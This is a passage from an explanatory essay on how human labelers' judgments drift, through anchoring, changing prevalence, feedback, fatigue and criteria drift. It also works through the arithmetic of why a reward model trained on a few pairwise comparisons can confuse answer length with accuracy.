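Later attempts to repeat these experiments had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran similar tests with students in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers. In the version closest to the original, where people stated the most they would pay, the correlations between number and price were all very close to zero, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. When people stated the lowest price at which they would sell, the correlations ranged from -0.11 to 0.21, and only the one for a financial calculator was statistically significant. They found no anchoring when people priced simple lotteries.

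Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the results differed. They ran three new experiments with 392 students, varying whether the anchor came from a social security number or a computer, and whether the study took place in a class or a laboratory. They found strong anchoring, near the middle of the range of earlier results, but neither variation explained why Fudenberg and colleagues had found so little. The effect was also significant when they pooled their data with the earlier studies, and they saw no sign that selective publication had produced it.

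But Yoon and colleagues note that one team failed to replicate an experiment with unpleasant noises, and that field experiments with real payments found weak effects or none. Anchoring on preferences probably exists but varies a lot in size, so we shouldn't expect a starting number to triple a labeler's ratings as it tripled some of the students' prices.

The evidence for anchoring is much stronger for questions of fact. When researchers asked people whether the Mississippi River was longer or shorter than 70 miles and then asked for its length, the median estimate was 300 miles. When the first question mentioned 2,000 miles instead, the median was 1,500. A large project later repeated classic anchoring experiments of this kind in 36 samples and found stronger effects than in the originals. This evidence is more relevant when a labeler estimates a quantity, such as the percentage of an answer's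 claims that are correct, than when she says how much she likes the answer.

Yoon and colleagues also found that anchoring was stronger when the starting numbers fell within the range of prices people would normally give. Every number on a scale from 1 to 5 is a normal rating, so a labeler who sees a colleague's score before choosing her own may be quite easy to anchor. However, none of these experiments tested ratings of text.

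### When clear cases become rare

The mix of items can also change while someone is labeling. If the editor is marking answers as pass or fail and the company keeps improving its chatbot, she will see fewer clear failures over time. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied how people judge items when the kind they are looking for becomes rarer.

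In one study, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The colors ran from very purple to very blue. For everyone, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the spectrum. For some participants, that share then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onward. By the end, these participants called many dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. When the share stayed at 50%, people's judgments didn't change.

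The shift appeared even when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots dropped all at once. In another study, they told some participants to label a dot the same way if they saw it again, and gave others the same instruction plus a chance at $10 for being consistent. Neither stopped the shift, although the payment reduced it on the study's main statistical measure. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

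Other studies in the series found that the same thing happens with richer material. Participants judged more borderline faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare. Participants who reviewed 240 research proposals rejected more ambiguous ones when unethical proposals became rare. Reviewing proposals is close to what the editor does, which suggests that she would start failing answers she had passed earlier. A reward model trained on all her labels would then receive contradictory marks for very similar answers.

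Range-frequency theory explains the shift well. When most dots are purple, a borderline dot ranks nearer the blue end than before. Likewise, when most answers are good, a borderline answer ranks nearer the bottom. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study in which Levari also extended the range of the rare category. This kept the borderline items in about the same relative position, and the shift became smaller or disappeared.

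For written material the effect may be small. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024), 138 students judged whether each of 240 short statements described mental illness. For about half the students, the share of clear cases fell from a third to about 4%, and these students came to count more statements as signs of illness. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that a study of this size had a 65% chance of detecting it.

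Not every attempt to repeat such findings has succeeded. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, an organization that repeats published psychology experiments, tested a claim that women call more bodies overweight when they see more thin ones. The effect among 201 participants was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. This may be because participants saw very few of the borderline bodies where a shift was most likely.

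Researchers also disagree about whether the concept itself changes or only the cut-off for applying it. Levari and colleagues describe a change in the concept, but the same data could come from someone whose idea of blue stays fixed while their cut-off moves. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), a conference abstract, reports evidence that more than the cut-off changes. Participants rated how similar colors looked, without sorting them into categories. The pattern of similarities was different when 90% of the colors came from one category than when the mix was even.

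A model learning from labels may err in the opposite direction. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on 1,000 items whose labels followed a fixed rule. One category made up about half of the first 500 items and about a tenth of the rest. When tested on a mix where that category was rare, the network recognized 61% of the rare items but nearly all of the common ones. An editor might therefore fail too many answers late in the job while the model trained on her labels fails too few. The two errors have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

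### Rare targets and the role of feedback

A larger body of research has found the opposite of Levari's result. When people search for something rare, such as a weapon in airport luggage or a tumor in a scan, they become less willing to report it, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%.

Researchers separate two possible causes with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's sensitivity (how well she can tell targets from other items) from her criterion (how much evidence she needs before she reports a target). The standard measures are

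sensitivity = z(hit rate) - z(false alarm rate)

criterion = -½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose the editor flags 84% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 16% of the good ones. Her sensitivity is 2 and her criterion is 0. If she later flags 69% of the bad answers and 7% of the good ones, her sensitivity is still 2, but her criterion has risen to 0.5. She can tell good answers from bad ones as well as before, but she needs more evidence to flag one.

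*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter on average, and their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of selective publication. More than half of the eligible results were left out because they lacked the necessary data.

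Feedback on people's answers seems to explain much of the conflict with Levari's result. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dots experiment online and gave each participant one session with feedback after every dot and one without. Blue dots fell from 50% to 10% in both sessions. As blue became rare, people called more borderline dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Abstract shapes gave much the same result, except that people who did the session with feedback first did not widen their category in the session without it.

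Lyu and colleagues suggest that people adjust their standard using whatever information they have. Without feedback, a participant can only notice that she is saying "blue" less often. She may suspect that she has become too strict, and so relax her standard. With feedback, she sees that most of her mistakes are false alarms, because few blue dots are left to miss, so she becomes stricter.

Trained professionals can shift their standards too. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 people who review blood samples at work to spot abnormal white blood cells, which can be a sign of leukemia. The share of images showing these cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became stricter, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Caruso and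 colleagues likewise found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every item than in studies that gave none, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

Removing feedback therefore reliably weakens the low-prevalence effect but reverses it only in some tasks. According to the literature review in the blood-cell paper, the widening is most consistent when people have no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have no clear standard for what counts as one. The editor's job often meets all three conditions, so if bad answers become rare, she is more likely to become too strict with borderline answers than to let bad ones through. If a supervisor corrects every mark, the opposite is more likely. Neither effect should matter much over ten labels, since the experiments changed the mix over a hundred trials or more, but a few hundred labels would be enough for one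 to appear.

The mix of examples in early practice may shift a labeler's standard more than the mix during the job itself. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used a phone app on which people labeled images of skin as cancer or harmless moles, in blocks of 80. After a block with feedback, people were stricter about calling something cancer in the next block if 20% of the images had shown cancer, and more lenient if 50% had. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. The effect of blocks with feedback was modest, but it was just as strong in the second half of the next block, and the time between blocks made no significant difference.

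If the editor's company starts her with a practice round in which the correct marks are known, the share of bad answers in that round could affect how strictly she marks real answers later. The practice round would then affect the reward model even if nobody used its data for training. Such effects may or may not be large in ordinary annotation work, such as labeling hate speech.

### Which shifts cancel in a comparison

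Comparisons avoid some of these problems because the editor doesn't have to decide how good is good enough. The derivation below uses the Bradley-Terry formula to show which problems they avoid. It is not an experimental finding.

Suppose that after a run of weak answers everything looks better to the editor by the same amount c. The gap between the two scores, which is all the formula uses, becomes

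(r(A) + c) - (r(B) + c) = r(A) - r(B)

The shift cancels, so she is as likely to pick A as before. Moving a cut-off between pass and fail has no effect either, because the formula has no cut-off. Other changes do affect her picks. The table uses the earlier example, in which A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, with the added assumption that A earns its points for accuracy and B for brevity.

| What changes | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Probability of picking A |
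|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Both answers gain 3 points | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| All scores double | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Only B gains 2 points | 2 | 2.5 | -0.5 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy counts half as much, brevity four times as much | 1 | 2 | -1 | 0.27 |

Doubling all the scores makes the editor more decisive but doesn't change her favorite. Shifting only one of the two scores can reverse her choice, which could happen within a pair if she reads A first and B looks better or worse by contrast.

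A change in weights can do the most lasting damage to a reward model, since the weights are what the model is supposed to learn. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the gap changes by

(change in weight) × (difference between A and B on that feature)

added up over all the features. The sum is zero for answers that don't differ on the features whose weights changed. For other pairs it is usually not zero, so early and late comparisons would teach the model different preferences.

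Range effects could change the weights even if the editor's priorities stay the same. Suppose she judges length relative to the shortest and longest answers she has seen. If the early answers all have between 50 and 100 words, a difference of 50 words covers the whole range. Once she has seen answers of up to 550 words, the same difference covers a tenth of it. Her comparison of two answers on length depends only on the difference between them and the width of the range, so a 50-word difference now counts for a tenth as much.

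Suppose A is more accurate than B, which adds 0.8 to the gap, but B is 50 words shorter, which subtracts 1 at first and only 0.1 later. The gap goes from -0.2 to 0.7, and the probability that she picks A rises from 0.45 to 0.67. No experiment described here shows that labelers rescale each feature separately in this way, but if they do, switching from ratings to comparisons wouldn't prevent it. The finding that colors look more or less alike depending on the mix is another reason for caution, because the gap changes if two answers start to seem more or less different.

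Comparisons also don't set a minimum standard, so if the company wants its chatbot to send only answers that are good enough, someone has to choose the lowest acceptable score. That person will probably look at some sample answers and decide which ones pass. Both anchoring and the mix of answers in the sample can affect those decisions.

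## What annotation studies find when order and time are tracked

Much of the evidence on shifting standards comes from experiments with dots, prices and medical images. A few studies of ordinary annotation work are closer to the editor's job. They recorded the position of each item or had the same people label it again weeks later. In these studies, position has a small effect on average, but individual labelers often change their minds.

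### A slight decline over fifty tweets

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for order effects in the labels that 908 people in the United States gave to 3,000 tweets. The tweets came in 60 random batches of 50, in random order. Fifteen people labeled each batch, and each person labeled only one, marking whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

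People called about 30% of the tweets hateful and 56% offensive, but they used both labels slightly less often as they went through a batch. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Over ten tweets, the same trend would amount to less than one point for either label.

The study can't show whether early tweets acted as anchors, because all fifteen people saw a batch in the same order. Suppose few of them call the third tweet offensive. The first two may have been vicious and made it look mild, or it may really be mild. The labels fit both explanations. Researchers would have to show people the same tweets in different orders to find out which is right.

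An average trend would also miss anchoring that works in both directions. A batch that opens with a vicious tweet might make labelers more lenient for the rest of the session, and one that opens with a harmless tweet might make them stricter. Across 60 batches the two effects could cancel, even if they were large for each person. The small average decline is therefore weak evidence of how much the first tweet affected any one labeler.

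The fixed order also makes the decline less certain. Only 60 tweets appeared at each position, and if a few more hateful ones happened to fall near the start, all fifteen labelers would have seen them there. The published standard errors are about as large as they would be if all 44,550 labels of each kind were independent.

As a rough correction, if two people's hate speech labels for the same tweet correlate at 0.3, the standard error should be multiplied by the square root of 1 + 14 × 0.3, or about 2.3. The hate speech trend is then 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2. People agreed more about offensive language, and a correlation of 0.4 leaves that trend 2.2 standard errors from zero. Both correlations are guesses based on how well different groups of labelers agreed. Beck and colleagues also mention that a failure of randomization could have produced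 the decline.

### Fatigue and the layout of the task

The labels came from an earlier experiment by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023), who randomly assigned people to five layouts of the same task. The table shows how often people used each label and how much that changed, in percentage points, from the first tweet to the fiftieth, based on Beck and colleagues' estimates. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

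| Layout | Called hateful | Change over batch | Called offensive | Change over batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 26.8% | -1.9 | 51.6% | -5.9* |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | -1.5 | 58.8% | -5.3* |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | -3.4* | 58.5% | -6.8* |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | -1.5 | 54.4% | -0.8 |
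| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | -5.8* | 59.0% | -3.2 |

Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue or boredom as the cause of the decline, mostly by elimination. If earlier questions and tweets changed how people saw later ones, the decline should depend on the layout in a way that makes sense. Hate speech labels hint at this, since they declined significantly only in the two layouts that asked about offensive language first. But offensive-language labels declined in layouts A, B and C, regardless of which question came first. All five layouts required two judgments on each of fifty tweets, so fatigue could have contributed in every one.

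Fatigue fits the results only partly. In layouts D and E, people went through the whole batch twice, so they should have been most tired on the second pass. The steep decline in hate speech labels in layout E fits this, but the nearly flat line for offensive language in layout D doesn't. Another possibility is that people got used to the material. Someone who has read forty offensive tweets may find the next one unremarkable, whatever the layout.

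A change in just a few labelers can also lower the average. If one labeler in eleven had stopped marking anything as hateful by the fiftieth tweet, and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by about 2.8 points.

Some evidence of this kind of disengagement comes from a task with correct answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a data set in which 2,571 crowd workers each labeled 200 small photographs, and identifies 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then declined sharply. Others passed the attention checks and declined gradually. An editor is unlikely to decline like this over ten pairs but might when labeling several hundred in an afternoon.

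### From layouts to trained models

Layout had a larger effect than position on the share of tweets people marked. Splitting the two questions across two screens raised the share of offensive labels by about seven percentage points. To check whether this carried over to trained models, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, separately on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested the models on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five layouts.

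The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. It ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Agreement between pairs of models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Models trained on identical labels can also disagree, so the layouts may not explain all of the disagreement.

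Kern and colleagues found that models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from other layouts. The five layouts may have changed how readily people used a label, or how carefully they worked, without changing what they considered hate speech.

The training sets were also far larger than the editor's and had three labels per tweet. When Kern and colleagues tried smaller sets, hate speech models trained on layout E needed more data than those trained on the other layouts to become acceptably accurate. They trained only one model at each size, so this is weak evidence that layout matters more when there are few labels.

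### Examples in the instructions

The first examples a labeler sees often come before the first item, in the instructions. Everyone in Kern and colleagues' experiment, whichever layout they used, read a tutorial with sample tweets that did or didn't contain hate speech, so the experiment can't show whether the samples influenced the labels. Beck and colleagues list this as a question for later research.

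In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found that people imitate the examples in their instructions when writing new items. The study covered 14 collections of test questions for language models, written by crowd workers who had read instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of a collection's examples shared one obvious wording, as did about 61% of the questions the workers wrote. In a collection about the duration of events, all three examples began with "how long", as did 88% of the questions in the finished test set.

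This could happen without imitation if the samples were typical of the task. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. The usual wording appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the instructions included samples and in 38% when they didn't. For the other task, it appeared in 32% with samples and 8% without. The study was tiny, but both differences are large.

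The habit also affected models. On questions about numbers in a text, a model trained only on the usual wording scored 76 out of 100 when the test questions used that wording and 32 when they didn't. Training on all the questions removed that gap. Across seven datasets, the average gap shrank from about 14 points to 4.

Writing questions is different from judging answers, and a phrase is easier to copy than a standard for judging. Still, an editor who brings in a second labeler will probably show that person a few marked answers first. If all the good ones happen to be short, the second labeler may learn to prefer short answers. The editor's early examples would then affect labels she didn't give herself, though no study described here tested this.

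### Labeling the same items twice

Asking people to label the same items again shows more directly whether their standard has moved. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of the category she is labeling, in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. They had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. On average, 81.7% of the labels were the same both times, according to Amershi's *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016).

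If an 18% mismatch came only from carelessness, roughly as many labels should change from yes to no as from no to yes. A test of symmetry checks for this. Someone who changes 37 of 200 labels would pass with a split of 20 to 17 and fail with a split of 25 to 12. Six of the nine experts failed, so their standards had probably shifted. The result doesn't show whether they shifted during the first session, in the four weeks between sessions, or during the second.

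A similar rate of mismatches doesn't necessarily mean that labels shifted in one direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two people label examples, with "annoying" as one of the labels. The researchers slipped 80 repeats into each person's queue. One person kept the same label on 61 of them (76%) and the other on 67 (84%). The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. These changes don't suggest a steady shift, but there were so few that only a very lopsided one could have been detected.

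The second person used "annoying" more often in a second batch, labeled on a different day. For one group of papers, the rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches but was flat within each one. A labeler may therefore start a new session at a different rate, much as the students in the pricing experiments settled on different price levels. For the first person, the rate was steady only after the first fifth of the items.

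Both people saw the items in random order, so any drift in level would have affected every group of papers about equally. Random order keeps drift from looking like a difference between groups, though it doesn't prevent drift. Shuffling would do the same for the editor if she had several hundred answers to label, but with ten, it could easily put most of the refund questions first.

### How grading changes the criteria

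Relabeling shows that a labeler's standard has changed but not how. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched standards change while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. In their 2024 paper, *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine experienced developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to each of a model's attempts to list the people, companies and other named things mentioned in tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, generated several possible checks for each one, and kept those that best matched the grades.

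The developers needed criteria in order to grade, but they worked out their criteria partly by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they saw it take two forms:

- **Adding criteria.** Five of the nine wanted a new criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated.
- **Reinterpreting criteria.** Five changed what an existing criterion meant. Two of them started by rejecting any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model made this mistake, they wanted to accept lists made up mostly of proper nouns.

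The second change may have depended on which outputs they saw. If the first twenty lists had been clean, the developers might have kept the strict rule and treated the first bad list as a clear failure. Instead, the model's usual performance became part of their idea of acceptable work. Range-frequency theory would predict a similar shift in ratings, but here the developers also changed the wording of the rule.

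One developer twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. These labels reflected a standard the developer no longer held, but they would have looked like careful work in a check for contradictions. Other participants went back and corrected their earlier grades, which is better for a reward model as long as the software lets them.

A single thumbs-up also doesn't show which criterion has changed. Three developers had trouble keeping every criterion in mind at once and wanted to grade each one separately. If a labeler becomes more lenient about proper nouns and stricter about hashtags, her share of positive grades may not change.

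The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour, so it can't show how common criteria drift is or whether it eventually stops. Nearly all the developers worked on a task that Shankar and colleagues had supplied, and people who had spent months on their own product might start with firmer criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would stabilize with more time, because developers were adapting them to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving.

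### Learning from outputs or overfitting to them

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the criteria people start with from those they add later. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. For each of three requests to a chatbot, each participant wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three answers and revised the criteria or added new ones.

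Some of the additions corrected mistakes. After one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule against those diets. She presumably held this view already but hadn't thought to write it down. Likewise, an editor who notices a new kind of error in her sixth pair will probably make later picks that are closer to what she wants.

Other added criteria reflected what the answers happened to contain. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting before reading the answers. Afterward, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods after seeing answers with clear formatting. The criteria of experts and ordinary users also became more alike, often because both groups praised features of the same answers.

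Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, a machine-learning term for learning the quirks of a small sample. They can't tell from their study, because everyone who worked on a request saw the same three answers. If a second group had read plain paragraphs and never asked for bullet points, the preference would look like a sampling accident. But even then, the dietitian might endorse bullet points after comparing many answers of both kinds, because seeing an example can reveal a preference that a person would have had anyway.

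### Do labelers get better?

Researchers disagree about whether a changing standard is a defect. Kulesza and colleagues emphasize that inconsistent labels are bad training data. Shankar and colleagues see refining the standard as part of the job. They compare the labeler to a judge who gives the best answer she can now and keeps thinking, and they question whether a fixed set of correct labels exists. Kern and colleagues describe a similar choice for task layouts. The effects of layout are noise if every tweet has a true label, but if the labels from every layout are equally valid, researchers change the concept when they choose a layout.

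The answer affects how a developer should use the labels. The last five picks deserve more weight if the editor understood her own standard better after the fifth pair, but the first five deserve more if she was getting tired. A developer can't tell which happened from the picks alone, because either could produce the same ten.

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, make the most detailed case that annotators learn as they label. They asked 25 people, including psychologists, parents and teenagers, to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. People became faster and more confident. On average, they kept only 65% of their technique labels, though the total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 in the first round and 1,816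 in the last).

Markiewicz and colleagues then used the first-round and last-round labels to train language models to find the techniques, and tested the models on the middle-round dialogues. The score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of techniques that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either list. If people labeled flattery and guilt, and the model labeled flattery and fear, the lists share one technique out of three and the score is 0.33.

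| How the model learned | First-round labels | Last-round labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 examples in the prompt | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| 10 examples in the prompt | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| 30 examples in the prompt | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Fine-tuning a smaller model | 0.268 | 0.275 |

Later labels did slightly better in every row, although the difference with three examples was negligible. The number of examples mattered much more. Going from 3 to 30 raised the score by about 0.07 to 0.08, while switching from early to late labels added at most 0.015. These results used techniques that at least three of five people had found. When the threshold was two people, the scores were worse overall and the difference between early and late labels was insignificant.

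The labelers also had a calibration session after the first round to ask questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. Markiewicz and colleagues avoided discussing any particular dialogue, but the session could still have changed how people applied the definitions. Its effect can't be separated from the effect of practice. People were also reading the last 30 dialogues for the second time, which may have helped them notice more.

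Another weakness of the test is that the same people produced the middle-round labels after the calibration session. If the session had moved everyone to a different standard, even a worse one, the last-round labels would probably still have predicted the middle-round labels better than the first-round labels did. The higher scores show that the later labels matched the labelers' later standard, not necessarily that they were more accurate.

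If everyone was learning to recognize the same techniques, their labels should have become more alike. Agreement rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the increase was not statistically significant. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts and fell slightly among everyone else. Practice may have helped people who already knew the subject, but many of the changed labels did not bring people closer to agreement. That doesn't rule out learning, because two people can each get a clearer idea of their own standard and still disagree.

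Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), people rated texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. The correlation between their ratings was weak the first time and 0.68 the second. Each person's new ratings correlated less with their own old ones (0.58 and 0.42) than with the other's new ones. Both seem to have moved toward a shared standard.

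But Gailit and colleagues had chosen 220 of the 250 texts because the original ratings were far apart. Some of those disagreements must have been chance lapses that were unlikely to recur on the same texts, so agreement would have risen even if nobody had learned anything. One rater also described a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, the rater felt more alert to signs of objectivity and may have rated the next texts as more objective. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects may have contributed to the original disagreement.

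### What would carry over to comparisons

None of these studies had people choose between two AI answers, and most had them sort items into categories. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a general reluctance to mark things, like the decline in the tweet study, would cancel out in a comparison. Fatigue would still matter if a tired labeler stopped reading and picked at random.

Suppose the editor would normally pick answer A over B with a probability of 0.82, but picks at random for one pair in five. The probability becomes

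0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.76

A reward model fitted to many such picks would still rank A first, but it would estimate a gap of about 1.1 between the scores, compared with 1.5 from an attentive editor's picks.

Criteria drift could reverse the ranking. If the editor decides halfway through that a refusal should include an apology, and only B has one, her later picks would train the model to rank B higher.

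Either cause could produce retest inconsistency in preference data, and a developer probably couldn't tell which from a single set of ten picks. If none of the editor's first five pairs involved a refusal, she could also add the apology rule without contradicting her earlier picks. The model would then have only her last few picks from which to learn the rule.

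## What a small set of comparisons leaves undecided

Even if the editor's standard stays fixed, unaffected by fatigue or the order of the pairs, her ten picks can produce a reward model she would reject. Several scoring rules may explain all ten picks equally well but score the next answer differently. This problem is called underspecification, and here it comes entirely from the sample.

### Eight pairs that can't tell accuracy from length

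Imagine that the editor cares only about accuracy, and that in each of her first eight pairs the more accurate answer is also the longer one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the answer she picks lead by one unit on both features every time. The reward model scores an answer as a × accuracy + b × length, and has to learn the weights a and b. The gap between the two scores is then a + b in every pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives her eight picks a joint probability of

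(1/(1 + exp(-(a + b))))^8

The weights appear only as a sum, so the comparisons don't determine how that sum is divided between accuracy and length. The table shows four pairs of weights that add up to 2.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Probability of each of the editor's eight picks | Probability of picking a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
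| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| -1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The model in the last row penalizes accuracy, but it fits her picks exactly as well as the model in the first row, which matches what she wants.

A larger sum always makes the eight picks more probable, so without some restraint the program would keep raising it. A common restraint is L2 regularization, which adds a charge for large weights. At one ordinary setting, the program minimizes

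8 × ln(1 + exp(-(a + b))) + ½ × (a² + b²)

For a given sum of weights, the sum of their squares is smallest when the weights are equal. For example, 1² + 1² is 2, but 2² + 0² is 4. The program therefore sets each weight to 0.98. The model then gives the same score to a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, although the editor would choose the accurate one.

Even the equal split depends on the units the developer uses to measure the features. If the developer records length in units half as large, the longer answer leads by two units instead of one, and the program gives length twice the weight of accuracy. Since each difference in length also counts double, length contributes four times as much as accuracy to the gap. With the same picks from the editor, the probability of picking the short accurate answer falls from 0.50 to 0.17.

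Without regularization, the random starting weights can decide which feature gets the larger weight. Both features differ by the same amount in all eight pairs (in the original units), so every training step changes both weights equally. The difference between the weights stays at its starting value however long training lasts.

### A pair that separates them

In the ninth pair, the accurate answer is short, the inaccurate one is long, and the editor picks the accurate one. The gap in this pair is a - b, so the difference between the weights now affects the fit. The table shows what the program learns from the original eight comparisons plus some number of this new kind.

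| Separating comparisons | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Probability of picking a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1.97 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

One comparison that separates accuracy from length breaks the tie between them, but the model still rewards length. If two answers are equally accurate and one is a unit longer, the model picks the longer one with a probability of 0.66. It takes eight such comparisons to offset the eight in which accuracy and length went together.

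Even a labeler with a fixed standard sometimes clicks on the wrong answer, and when a single label breaks a tie, that mistake can change what the model learns. If the editor picks the better answer 82% of the time, as in the earlier example, there is an 18% chance that she picks the long, inaccurate answer in the ninth pair. The two weights would then swap, and the model would rank length above accuracy.

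A small set may, by chance, contain no pair that separates the features. If one pair in ten separates them, a random set of ten will contain none about 35% of the time.

A system can also look for such pairs on purpose. In a study by Merker and colleagues, a robot sorts features into those it learned well from demonstrations, those the demonstrations covered poorly, and those that don't matter for the task. It discards what it inferred about the poorly covered features, then asks people to choose between movements that differ on them. In simulations, this beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

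Separating pairs are also useful for testing a finished model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes pairs of responses of roughly equal length that differ mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon. Correlations alone wouldn't show which feature a model relies on, for the same reason that the editor's first eight pairs don't.

### How many coincidences survive

Length is only one of many features that could match the editor's picks. One answer in a pair may use the customer's name, end with a question or mention a date. Suppose there are 1,000 such features, all irrelevant to her. Each favors one of the two answers in every pair, and agrees with her pick half the time by chance, independently from pair to pair. After n comparisons, the expected number that have agreed with every pick is

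1000 × (½)^n = 1000/2^n

The last column of the table describes a different kind of feature, which favors the more accurate answer in 90% of pairs.

| Comparisons | Unrelated features expected to match every pick | Chance that at least one does | Chance that a feature tracking accuracy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 | 98% | 43% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 62% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 12% |

A reward model can also give a feature a negative weight, so a feature that always favors the rejected answer fits just as well. Including such features doubles the expected numbers.

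In the middle columns, each extra comparison halves the number of features that survive, so about 20 comparisons would reduce even a million features to one. This assumes that the features are unrelated and the labels are accurate, which is often not true of real data.

The main problem is that some features correlate with accuracy, and these take far more comparisons to rule out than unrelated ones. Length may well be one of them, since a complete answer often needs more words. If length had nothing to do with accuracy, the two would agree on all eight pairs in only one of 256 sets. If they agreed on 90% of pairs, this would happen in 43% of sets, so drawing eight new pairs could easily lead to the same confusion between length and accuracy. If 20 features each agreed with accuracy 90% of the time, two or three of them would still match every pick after 20 comparisons.

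Features can also be correlated. An answer with more words usually has more sentences and more paragraphs. Correlation doesn't change the average number of features that survive, but they tend to survive in groups. If a developer discovers that the model rewards word count and removes that feature, the model may start to reward paragraph count instead.

Rare features are harder to rule out than common ones. Suppose a feature, such as an apology, distinguishes the two answers in only one pair in five. After ten comparisons, about 240 of 1,000 such irrelevant features will have come up at least once and appeared only in the winning answer each time. After 50 comparisons, about five will remain. Each explains only a few picks, so the reward model would give it less weight than it gave length, but together they could have a noticeable effect.

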